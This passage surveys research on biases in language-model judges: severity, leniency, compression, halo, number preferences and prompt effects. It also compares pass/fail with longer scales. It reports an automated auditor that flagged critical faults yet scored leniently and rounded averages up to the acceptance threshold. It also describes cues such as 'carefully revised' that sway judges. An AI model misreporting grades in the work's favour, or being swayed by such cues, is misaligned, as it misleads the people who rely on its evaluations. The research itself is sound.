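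Luna scored the learner essays much more severely than the human raters did. On grammar, it gave the lowest of five levels to 192 of 258 essays, while the human raters gave that level once in 516 ratings. Across all six traits, Luna's scores matched the human label exactly in 14% of cases. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to each of its scores, exact matches rose to 47%, close to the 51% rate at which the raters matched each other. They chose this shift after seeing the results, so 47% is optimistic, but it shows that much of the error was a constant offset.

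Part of the offset also came from rounding the human ratings. Each learner essay had two human ratings per trait, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded their average to a whole level, with halves rounded up. Nearly half of the averages ended in .5, so rounding raised the human labels by 0.23 levels on average. Against the unrounded averages, Luna's offset shrinks from −1.28 to −1.04 and Gemini's from −0.77 to −0.54. Rounding halves down instead of up nearly eliminates the Decider's offset. Anyone who reports an offset of a few tenths of a level should therefore say how they rounded.

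Judges can also be severe on text written by models, as they were on the assistant replies in HelpSteer2. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded reports it had written on possible racial bias in sentencing, and still scored them 0.05 lower overall than human evaluators did on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was widest for the reports' discussion of the limits of their data, which the judge scored 0.75 and people scored 0.94.

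### Weak texts marked up, strong texts marked down

An average offset can hide different errors at the two ends of the scale. Sunkavalli sorted the Portuguese essays into fifths by human score. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human graders and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Even a perfect judge would produce some of this pattern, so not all of it is evidence of compression.

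Because of regression to the mean, a judge's scores tend to be higher than the human scores for the lowest-scoring essays and lower for the highest-scoring ones. A human score reflects the essay's quality plus some error, for instance because one grader is stricter than another. The lowest-scoring group therefore contains weak essays and also some better essays that their graders scored too low. A judge that doesn't share the graders' error will score those better essays higher. The highest-scoring group contains some essays that graders scored too high, and the judge will score those lower.

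Suppose the human score is $h = q + e$, where $q$ is the essay's quality and $e$ is a random error with an average of zero. Suppose also that the judge always returns exactly $q$. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the average gap between the judge and the human grader, for essays with human score $h$, is

$$E[q \mid h] - h = -(1-\lambda)(h-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean human score, and $\lambda$ is the reliability of the human scores, the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. If $\lambda$ were 0.7, this perfect judge would appear to score essays 60 points too high when humans scored them 200 points below the mean, and 60 points too low when humans scored them 200 points above it.

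Grouping items by the judge's scores can make the human ratings, rather than the judge's, look compressed. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) grouped items by a judge's bias score and compared the human scores in each group. People scored higher than the judge where the judge had scored low, and slightly lower where it had scored high.

Sunkavalli used the two raters of each English essay to separate compression from this effect. He grouped the essays by the first rater's score but compared the judge with the second rater, whose errors should average out within each group because they did not affect the grouping. A judge that still gives relatively high scores to the weak groups and low scores to the strong ones is compressing the scale. As a check, Sunkavalli also put the first rater in the judge's place. Where he found compression, this check gave a slope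 in the opposite direction, so the grouping could not have created the compression.

All 11 judges compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, which had long narrative essays, the typical judge exaggerated the differences between weak and strong writing. The Portuguese essays had only one human score each, so the figures of +62 and −216 are upper limits. On the two English sets with compression, the judges' average offsets were about −24% and −30% of the range, so strong essays probably lost more points than weak ones, and weak essays probably didn't gain any.

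On the learner essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the judges were both too severe and used too narrow a range of scores. Gemini scored the weakest group of essays an average of 0.59 levels below the human labels, and the strongest group 1.09 levels below. For each extra level in the human label, the scores of Jev and the three language models rose by less than half a level. Between two human raters, the rise is exactly half a level, because they also disagree with each other. The judges' compression is larger than this comparison suggests, because their scores were compared with the average of two human ratings, which contains less error than a single rating.

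Central tendency, the preference for the middle of the scale, is clearest in a study that used images rather than text. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for dementia. The scale runs from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock), and the test set had about 100 drawings at each level.

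GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, but it often avoided the ends of the scale. When people had scored a drawing 0, GPT-5 usually gave it a 1 (57 of 97 drawings), and when they had scored it 5, GPT-5 usually gave it a 4 (60 of 100). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet avoided the ends even more. Raising a low score can hide severe impairment, while lowering a high score mostly causes unnecessary follow-up.

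At the ends of the scale, a judge can err only toward the middle, since no drawing can score below 0 or above 5. GPT-5 erred toward the middle on 34.0% of the drawings, compared with 25.6% for an image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on drawings from the same source. The difference is statistically significant but moderate. Both were within one point of the human score for about 91% of the drawings, but the classifier's average error was smaller, at 0.52 points against 0.67. The classifier had the advantage of learning from these human scores.

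Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a scoring habit rather than poor perception, because GPT-5 did give some drawings a 5. But it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4 and to only 22 of those that people had scored 5. A judge that could tell the two groups apart and was merely cautious should give more 5s to the better group. GPT-5 may have been unable to distinguish a 4 from a 5.

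### Halo in essay scores

Sunkavalli's findings on halo, the correlation between sub-scores that quality does not explain, depended on the comparison. On the Portuguese essays, halo averaged .26 across the 12 judges and ranged from .15 to .49. The trained English raters averaged .15 on a different set of essays, so the judges seemed to have more halo than people.

That comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics. Sunkavalli then had the judges score two of the English sets on the same traits as the human raters and analyzed all the scores together. On one set, the judges' median halo was .19, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was .37, compared with .53 and .59. No judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher value.

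Most of the reversal came from a change in the human figures, which had been between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli analyzed the human raters alone. Halo estimates from separate analyses are therefore not comparable. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because he ran the second comparison after seeing the result of the first.

### Which differences explain the direction

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table sets out the main ones for the studies that scored text.

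| Study | Texts | Source of the reference | Expected answer shown to judge | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues | Model answers | GPT-4 preferences | No | High, bunched |
| Son and colleagues | Mostly model solutions | Correct or incorrect, checked by people | No | High for Qwen3, spread out for GPT-OSS |
| Abdoli and colleagues | Model answers | One native speaker per answer | Yes, within the criteria | High for four of five judges |
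| Sunkavalli, Portuguese | Student essays | Website graders | No | Low for 11 of 12 judges |
| Sunkavalli, English | Student essays | Two trained raters | No | Low for all 11 judges |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Essays, dialogues and answers | Mostly averages of several raters | No | Low on six of seven panels |

The studies in the table don't clearly show whether the type of text affects scores. Model answers tend to score high and student essays low, but the assistant replies in HelpSteer2 and the sentencing reports also scored low, and no study varied authorship while keeping everything else the same. Son and colleagues came closest, with correct solutions by experts and by models for the same problems. The larger GPT-OSS judge scored the expert's solution above the average incorrect solution only 49% of the time, whereas the average score of all correct solutions was above it 81% of the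 time. However, the experts often wrote brief sketches, so the judge may have been reacting to missing steps rather than to the author.

A judge's offset depends on which human graders it is compared with. Abdoli and colleagues report that their Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones, so the same judge could look harsher when compared with the Egyptian graders. Sunkavalli recalculated the Portuguese offsets from the judges' own average instead of the human scores. This moved the zero point but did not change the order of the judges or the 219-point spread. The finding that 11 of 12 judges were severe therefore depends on how strict the website graders were, but the large differences between judges do not.

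A reference answer can make a judge's scores more or less accurate. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared how judges marked when given no solution, a correct solution or a deliberately false one. The correct solution reduced their errors. The false solution raised their average error to between 22% and 38% of the available marks, compared with about 5% for human markers. The judges gave some correct student answers almost no marks because those answers differed from the false solution.

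Showing a judge a correct reference can also make it too severe. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges on finding errors in text. When each question had one right answer, showing the judge that answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.92. On another benchmark, FRANK, the reference was only one of many acceptable texts. Showing it there didn't help and led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the score attached to a reference answer also shifted judges' scores substantially.

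The lack of a reference answer cannot by itself explain the high scores that Girrbach and colleagues found. The essay judges also had no reference answer, but they gave low scores. The Arabic criteria contained the expected facts, and four of the five judges were still lenient.

Different models gave very different scores to the same texts with the same prompt. A single judge's offset can also vary. In the essay audit, Llama 3.3 70B was lenient in one language and severe in the other, and a new version of a model could also shift the scores. The form of the rubric had a large effect too. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same Portuguese essays, the judges' severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the rubric barely changed the order of the judges in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

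Several other settings had little effect on the direction of the error. In the essay audit, removing randomness from the judges' output changed average scores by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. Rao and Callison-Burch tried asking for all criteria at once, requesting more reasoning and using more expensive models, but the language models remained severe on the same six panels each time.

Rilke and Sliwka found less leniency when the model had a clear standard. In their third study, GPT-5-mini rated online workers who had typed words from blurry images. The prompt gave each worker's result on one page, along with the average and spread for all workers. Leniency was much weaker than in the executive ratings, although 57% of the workers still received the middle score on the verbal scale. Both the leniency and the preference for the middle disappeared when the scale referred to fifths of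 the workforce. The executive ratings involved a different task as well as a different standard, so comparing them with the third study does not isolate the effect of either.

Examples only partly helped with the clock drawings. When Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, GPT-5 recognized 52% of the 5s, up from 22%, but only 41% of the 0s, up from 35%. They also removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case these made the model cautious. The scores got worse, so the medical wording is unlikely to be the cause.

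The deeper explanations are still conjecture. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges are lenient because most answers look good when seen alone. Rilke and Sliwka point to the positive tone of models' training texts, while Zhang and colleagues point to training on human preferences. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the low scores arose because human raters followed conventions that the judges' rubrics left out. They propose giving the same rubrics to untrained human readers. If those readers also scored too low, the rubric would be the more likely cause, and a different judge would not fix the problem.

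## Why scores rise or bunch together

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardized tests, describes how a judge chooses a score. The judge makes a noisy estimate of the text's quality. Cut points divide the range of possible estimates into bands, one for each score, and the judge reports the score whose band contains its estimate. In this model, a judge is lenient if its estimates are too high or its cut points are too low. Its scores bunch together if most of its estimates fall in one band.

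### Impressions and cut points

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted a model of this kind to the scores of seven judges. For a text of quality $\theta$, the probability that the judge gives a score of $k$ or higher is

$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta_k)}}.$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the cut point between $k-1$ and $k$, and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the scores respond to quality. A text exactly on a cut point is equally likely to score on either side of it. A text 0.3 above the cut point for a 4 gets at least a 4 in 57% of runs if $\alpha$ is 1, and in 95% if $\alpha$ is 10.

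Suppose the quality of a large batch of texts is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that there is no noise. A judge using a 1–5 scale with cut points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 gives an average score of 3.0. The table compares this judge with two others that have the same impressions but different cut points.

| Cut points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Random pairs that tie |
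|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 3.0 | 27% |
| −2, −1, 0, 1 | 2% | 14% | 34% | 34% | 16% | 3.5 | 28% |
| −3, −2.5, −1, 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 15% | 77% | 7% | 3.9 | 63% |

Lowering every cut point by 0.5 raises the mean to about 3.5 and the share of 4s and 5s from 31% to 50%, but it barely changes the number of ties. The judge in the last row has a very wide band for a 4, so most texts get that score and most pairs tie. Correcting leniency may therefore not reduce bunching.

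A pass/fail verdict has a single cut point, the pass mark. The judge passes 31% of the texts if the pass mark is 0.5, and 50% if it is 0. A low pass mark could explain why the trivia judges tested by Thakur and colleagues were lenient.

The severity term in the rating model from *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* measures the same kind of upward shift. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies such a model to hate speech ratings, where a "severe" rater is one who is slower to call a comment hateful.

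A developer cannot tell from scores alone whether a judge's impressions are too favorable or its cut points are too low. The formula contains only the difference $\theta-\beta_k$, so adding 0.5 to every impression has the same effect as subtracting 0.5 from every cut point. To find the cause, the developer has to change one part of the grading request and score the same texts again.

### Texts that look good alone

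Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look good when seen alone. This is a claim about the judge's impressions, not its cut points. Their data do not test it, because a test would require scoring the same answers both alone and beside a better one.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* comes closest to testing whether a judge needs something to compare a text with. Five judges scored responses on a 1–5 scale, with and without a reference answer worth full marks. Without the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses. Adding it changed between 35% and 49% of scores, depending on the judge and the benchmark, and brought the judges' rankings closer to people's. This supports the idea that judges need a comparison, but the better rankings don't prove that the judges became less lenient.

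The lack of a comparison is unlikely to be a general explanation, because the judges in Sunkavalli's audit scored essays severely and GPT-5-mini gave higher scores on average when it rated five executives at once.

A developer can test whether a judge overrates texts for lack of a comparison by adding an excellent answer to the prompt. If that is the cause, weak texts should lose points while strong ones keep theirs. If every score falls by about the same amount, low cut points are a more likely explanation.

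### Levels that nobody defined

Many grading prompts, such as the 1–10 prompt by Zheng and colleagues, name a scale without describing its levels. The judge then has to set its own boundaries between scores, and small changes in wording can move them.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had judges score the same answers to benchmark questions from 1 to 10, with and without an instruction to be strict. The instruction lowered the average score from about 8.5 to about 5.5. There were no human scores to show which average was more accurate.

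Clearer standards sometimes help, as when GPT-5-mini rated online workers by which fifth of the workforce they fell into. But Choi and colleagues found that more detailed instructions mainly made judges less sensitive to typos and rewording, and hardly improved their ability to tell texts apart.

If adding a word such as "strict" to the prompt shifts scores across the board but largely preserves the ranking of the texts, the scale's levels are probably undefined. Similarly, if two judges rank texts similarly but their scores differ by a roughly constant number of points, they are probably using different cutoffs between levels.

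### Faults found but not counted

Defining the levels doesn't guarantee that a judge will apply them. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose publishing research as a package of files that records the claims, code, results and failed attempts. They built an automated auditor that reads a package, lists its faults by severity and scores it from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using a rubric that describes what each score means.

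In a test, the auditor found 95 of 115 faults planted in 23 packages made from machine learning papers, five in each package. It caught every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment and every claim that went far beyond its evidence. But it caught only 5 of the 23 experiments linked to a nonexistent claim, probably because it worked through the claims one by one and never checked the full list of experiments.

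One type of planted fault was a claim in favor of an approach that the package's records listed as a dead end. The auditor noticed all 23 and marked 22 as critical. Under the rubric, a package should get a 1 when its records contradict its claims and a 2 when its documentation is merely boilerplate, but the auditor gave a 3 or a 4 in all 22 critical cases.

The auditor also reported an overall average for each package. In 17 of the 23 cases, it rounded this average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold.

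In these cases, the auditor was lenient even though it had identified the fault and the rubric specified the score. The result comes from a single auditor, and the packages it reviewed had passed an automated check of their structure before the faults were added. Their generally good quality may have outweighed one serious fault in the auditor's scoring. That would explain the scores of 3 and 4, but not the rounding, which is an arithmetic error in the package's favor. Liu and colleagues conclude that models should list faults and a fixed calculation should set the grade.

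This problem is easy to spot when a judge explains its scores. If the pharmacy's judge writes that a summary omits the ulcer warning but still gives it an 8, it has identified the omission without lowering the score for it. A few lines of code can also recompute any average the judge reports.

### Favorite numbers

Some models are more likely to produce certain numbers even when they have no text to grade. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five open models for a random whole number within the range of a grading scale. They recorded the probability each model gave to every number, averaged over ten wordings of the request. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability.

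All five models preferred some numbers over others. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 7B, a model trained as a judge, preferred the highest numbers. Gemma 2 9B preferred both ends of the range, and Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B tended to pick 1. The preferences of Qwen and Mistral changed with the range, and describing a grading task before asking for the number changed the models' preferences considerably. A preference measured on one task may therefore not apply to another.

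Asato and colleagues then tested whether these preferences distort grading. If they do, removing them should bring the scores closer to human ones. For each number $y$, the correction is

$$B(y) = \log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y),$$

where $U(y)$ is the probability under an even spread and $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ is the probability that the model gave in the random-number task. On a 0–5 scale, the even share is one-sixth. If a model picked 5 half the time, $B(5)$ would be $\log(1/3)$. Adding $B(5)$ to the model's internal score for a 5 during grading divides the weight of that number by three, before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A multiplier, tuned on separate human-scored examples, sets the strength of the correction.

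The correction helped on three of four tasks when the random-number request included the task description. For summary coherence, the average squared gap from human scores fell from 2.15 to 1.02, and it shrank for all five models. For the similarity of sentence pairs, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of that gain came from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four models rose by only about 0.02 on average.

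The correction helped little on the fourth task, which was rating how helpful an assistant's reply was. People most often gave the top score of 4, but four of the five models gave most replies a 3. These models had shown little preference for 3 in the random-number task, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. Their scores bunched for some other reason. Number preference therefore causes some error, but it doesn't explain bunching or leniency in general.

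In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these preferences by comparing four small open models before and after alignment. Alignment is the training that teaches a raw language model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The models rated machine translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. Their scores varied widely before alignment but often clustered around 8 afterward. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) also links models' habitual number choices to instruction tuning, a part of alignment.

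The effect varied by model and language. Sato and colleagues measured it with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when values cluster sharply around one point. For English–German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 to 128, compared with 1.48 for the human scores. Kurtosis also rose in all 12 grammar correction comparisons. But across seven language pairs, it rose in only 15 of 28 comparisons, 12 of which involved Gemma or Mistral. Scores did not cluster strongly for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, perhaps because alignment data contain little of either language.

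Alignment also made the models better judges overall. Their scores correlated more closely with human translation scores in 24 of the 28 comparisons, and all four declines involved Gemma, which had the strongest clustering. The wide spread before alignment may partly reflect random answers from models that did not follow the instructions well, so more varied scores alone are not a good reason to choose an unaligned model.

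A judge probably has a number preference if it mostly gives the same score to sets of texts that people grade very differently. The pharmacy could test for this by adding summaries with wrong doses and missing warnings. If these also get mostly 8s, the score depends little on the text. Asking the judge for random numbers is a less reliable test, as the helpfulness task showed.

### Order, labels and scored examples

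Prompt details unrelated to the text can also change the text's score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* first gave its five judges a prompt that listed the score descriptions from 1 to 5, used ordinary numerals and included no reference answer. It then changed one detail at a time, with the judges' randomness setting at zero. The table shows the share of scores that changed on one benchmark, BiGGen Bench, for GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen3 8B.

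| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer worth a 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Most of the changes were small. When the levels were reversed, for example, GPT-4o's scores changed by an average of 0.29 points overall, and by about 1.2 points among the scores that changed. Changing the order or labels of the levels also had little effect on the overall distribution of scores, except with Qwen3 8B. Order and labels can therefore change an individual text's score, but they do little to explain why a judge's average is high.

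Scored examples had a larger effect on the distribution. The researchers had noticed this while using a judge to grade a financial advice assistant, when adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In the experiment, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to the reference answer's score when that answer was worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. Reference answers worth 5 points did not draw scores disproportionately toward 5, and they gave the best agreement with human rankings.

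The experiment does not show whether the judges were copying the number or learning from the example, because the example's quality changed along with its number. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the weaker references to match the description of each score. It may be reasonable for a judge to move its cut points when given a real 2-point answer. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tries to use this sensitivity to steady the judge's scale by adding a scored answer from the same category.

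To detect these effects, a developer can score a sample twice, with the levels in opposite orders. Frequent score changes in both directions suggest that many texts lie near a cut point. If scores gather around an example's score, replacing that example with one that has a different score should move the whole group.

### Human rating habits

Judges may also have learned from people to give generous or cautious scores. GPT-5-mini's ratings of chief executives resembled managers' ratings of their staff, but this doesn't prove that the model learned to score this way from people.

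In the translation scores from Sato and colleagues, human scores had a different distribution for each language pair, while the aligned models' distributions had very similar shapes. The models were therefore not reproducing the habits of the people who rated those translations, though this is only a partial test of whether models copy human raters.

Judge models could have learned a general habit, such as treating 8 as a polite score for decent work. Unaligned models had also learned from large amounts of human writing but did not cluster around 8, which suggests that reading human ratings is not enough to create the habit. Training on human preferences might add it, but this is a conjecture because unaligned models are poor at following grading instructions. Judges also favor different scores, which a single habit shared by all human raters would not produce. On a 1–5 scale, DeepSeek-V3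 favored a 5, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small favored a 4.

If a judge's scores reflect the scoring customs of a particular field, they should change when the prompt presents the same task and levels without the field's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues tried a prompt without medical terms for the clock drawings, and the results suggested that medical scoring customs were not the cause.

### Surface cues inside the judge

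Xu and colleagues studied how irrelevant remarks around an answer affect a judge, then looked for the cause inside the model. They added cues to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, leaving the facts and reasoning unchanged. Some cues named a strong or weak model as the author. Others were claims that most reviewers had found the answer helpful or unhelpful, or that someone had carefully revised it.

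Surface cues in this study made judges harsher more often than they made them lenient. Unfavorable cues lowered the average scores given by all seven judges, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B on the 1–10 scale. Favorable cues raised average scores by at most 0.24 points, even excluding two kinds of praise that backfired. With Llama 3.1 8B, only the claim of careful revision clearly raised scores, by about 0.8 points. A note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered this judge's scores on all nine benchmarks.

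The internal analysis covered three open models. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same answer with and without a cue. For each type of cue, the differences followed a few consistent directions, which became clearer in the later layers.

To test whether a direction affects the score, they added it to the hidden state of an answer that had no cue and let the model finish:

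$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the original hidden state, $v$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The judge then scored the answer as if the unfavorable cue were present. Subtracting the direction from an answer that did have the cue returned the score almost to its original level. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different type of cue had an effect in between, so the types seem to share part of their internal representation.

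These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the hidden state changed the score in both directions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the interventions don't show cues normally work only through this route. The researchers also estimated the directions from cases where a cue had moved the score a lot, then chose the strength that had the greatest effect without breaking the output. The size of the shifts is therefore weak evidence of how strongly cues affect ordinary grading.

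Xu and colleagues also used the directions to build a simple predictor of whether an unfavorable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, it ranked a penalized answer as more at risk than an unpenalized one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text and 50% for guessing.

The study explains how a remark about an answer can change its score, but not why a judge rates ordinary answers at 8.5. Telling the judges to be strict lowered that average by three points, but unfavorable cues still lowered scores more than favorable ones raised them, so a stricter prompt is unlikely to remove this bias. Developers without access to a model's hidden states can still detect the bias by adding a sentence such as "This response has been carefully revised" to a sample of texts and scoring them again.

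## Choosing between pass/fail and a longer scale

A developer who asks for only pass or fail doesn't have to define the difference between a 3 and a 4. The engineer Hamel Husain recommends this in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), part of an FAQ about testing AI products on his website, hamel.dev.

Husain argues that choosing between pass and fail makes people think more clearly about what they want. Their labels also become more consistent, because people using a longer scale disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. They cannot avoid a hard decision by picking a middle score, they label faster, and they need a smaller sample to detect a difference. To track gradual progress, Husain suggests using several small checks, such as whether a text contains each of five expected facts, instead of rating its accuracy from 1 to 5.

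Husain gives no measurements, and most of the advice is about people who label texts. The advice still matters for language model judges because developers check them against those people's labels.

The claim about clearer decisions is the easiest to accept. A pharmacy that labels leaflet summaries pass or fail has to decide whether a missing ulcer warning is enough to reject one, while on a 1–5 scale it can give the summary a 3 and leave the question open. A scale can also settle the question if it includes a rule such as "a summary that omits the main warning gets at most a 2." Even with pass/fail, the prompt has to include the pharmacy's decision, because the judge model has no other reliable way to get it.

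### How many texts each format needs

The claim about smaller samples conflicts with a classical result in statistics. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a developer estimates $\mu$ by averaging a grader's exact measurements of $n$ samples. This average has variance $\sigma^2/n$.

Now suppose the grader reports only whether each text is above a fixed pass mark, which happens to be the median. The share of texts that pass has a variance of $0.25/n$. If average quality rises by a small amount $\delta$, this share rises by $\delta/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$. Dividing the variance of the share by the square of that rate of change gives the variance of the estimate of $\mu$:

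$$\frac{0.25/n}{1/(2\pi\sigma^2)} = \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Splitting the measure at its median therefore keeps only $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the information about the mean, so the developer needs 57% more texts for the same precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $0.3\sigma$ between two versions of its summarizer, the pharmacy would need about 175 exact measurements or about 275 pass/fail verdicts per version.

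Real scales also lose some information because they round quality to a few levels. The table compares several formats under the same assumptions. The two five-level rows use the cut points of two judges from the earlier example, one with evenly spaced levels and one that gives most texts a 4.

| Format | Share of texts at each score, lowest first | Information kept | Texts needed to match 100 exact measurements |
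|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, half pass | 50%, 50% | 64% | 157 |
| Pass/fail, most pass | 16%, 84% | 44% | 228 |
| Pass/fail, nearly all pass | 7%, 93% | 27% | 372 |
| Three levels | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% | 123 |
| Five levels, evenly spaced | 7%, 24%, 38%, 24%, 7% | 91% | 110 |
| Five levels, bunched at 4 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 15%, 77%, 7% | 64% | 156 |

Pass/fail is least informative when nearly every text gets the same verdict. Similarly, if the judge gives most texts a 4 on a five-level scale, the scale is no more informative than pass/fail with the pass mark at the median. Using more than five levels adds little, since even ten well-placed levels keep only about 98% of the information.

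Checks that every text fails are also uninformative. *SLR-EVAL* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software design, uses 1,726 criteria across 58 tasks and gives weighted credit for each criterion an agent satisfies. With about 30 criteria per task, the total can show small differences between agents. But 35.6% of the criteria were not satisfied by any of the 23 agents, so those criteria could not show which agent was better.

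Husain could still be right about sample size if graders used a longer scale very inconsistently. On the evenly spaced five-level scale, random errors would have to move roughly 44% of the scores up or down by one level before pass/fail gave a better estimate. That figure assumes the pass/fail verdicts contain no random errors, and it could be higher if they do.

Lasting differences between graders are a bigger problem than random errors, because a larger sample reduces only the random errors. If one pharmacist grades the old version and a stricter colleague grades the new one, the comparison will be wrong whether they use pass/fail or a longer scale. Having both pharmacists grade both versions solves this.

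Pass/fail may also be the better choice if it is faster. If people can give a pass/fail label in less than about 70% of the time they need to give a score on the evenly spaced scale, they can label enough extra texts to make up for the lost information. For a model judge, the time saved is usually negligible.

The calculation applies only to average quality. A pharmacy may care more about the share of acceptable summaries, because an excellent summary doesn't make up for one that omits a warning. Pass/fail verdicts measure that share directly.

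### Experiments that favor two values

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much higher agreement between judges and people on a two-value scale than on a three-value scale. The study tested deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 questions, and three agents answered every question. Nine human annotators and three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

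Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and people with macro F1. For each verdict, F1 combines how often people agreed when the judge gave it with how often the judge agreed when people gave it. Macro F1 is the average across verdicts, and a perfect score is 1. It was 0.53–0.57 with three verdicts and 0.72–0.76 with two. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell good reports from bad ones.

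However, the judges never answered a pass/fail question. The researchers got the two-value figures by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This removed all disagreements between those two verdicts, so agreement improved even though the judges' answers stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge grades better when asked for pass or fail.

Merging the verdicts also made the grading stricter, lowering the three agents' overall scores by 6 to 8 points out of 100 without changing their order. Counting partial satisfaction as a pass would have raised the scores by similar amounts. Merging a middle level into one of its neighbors therefore also sets the pass mark.

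In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch report a similar contrast on CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations judged on several kinds of criteria. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time for factual accuracy, the only pass/fail criterion, but only 38–58% of the time for four criteria with ordered levels (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity).

This comparison has only one pass/fail criterion, so the difference could be due to either the format or the subject. Factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness. On the ordered criteria, Gemini was within one level of the reference in 85–93% of cases, so most of its errors were small. The reference labels also came from a language model, though labels from a second round of annotation on 50 conversations mostly matched them.

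Gemini was lenient on CHARM-100, with total scores averaging 0.17 above the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement also depended heavily on the choice of judge. In a separate run with a few graded examples in the prompt, exact agreement across all six criteria was 60% for Gemini, 51% for GPT-5.4-nano and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against treating their results as a general ranking of formats.

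### Why agreement rises with fewer categories

A five-level scale has four boundaries where a slight change in the judge's assessment changes the score, while pass/fail has only one. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much this matters. Its 25 judges rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5, using pairs of instructions with the same meaning but different wording. Each judge also received identical instructions twice, which showed how often its scores changed for reasons other than wording.

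Six judges changed their scores under identical instructions too often to allow a useful comparison. For the other 19, rewording the instructions reduced the share of matching scores by an average of 18.1 percentage points beyond the judge's normal variation. The benchmark also had three tasks with only two possible answers, where the average drop was between 3.4 and 5.7 points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues then merged scores of 1 to 3 into "low" and scores of 4 and 5 into "high", without running the judges again. This reduced the loss from rewording from 18.1 to 7.4 points, removing 59% of the measured instability. Coherence still had the largest loss of the four tasks, which suggests that it is also harder to judge consistently.

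A different pass mark would have removed a different share of the score changes. If the changes had all been one-point moves spread evenly across the four boundaries, keeping only one boundary would have removed about 75% of them. More than a quarter of the changes probably crossed the boundary between 3 and 4, because many summaries were close to it.

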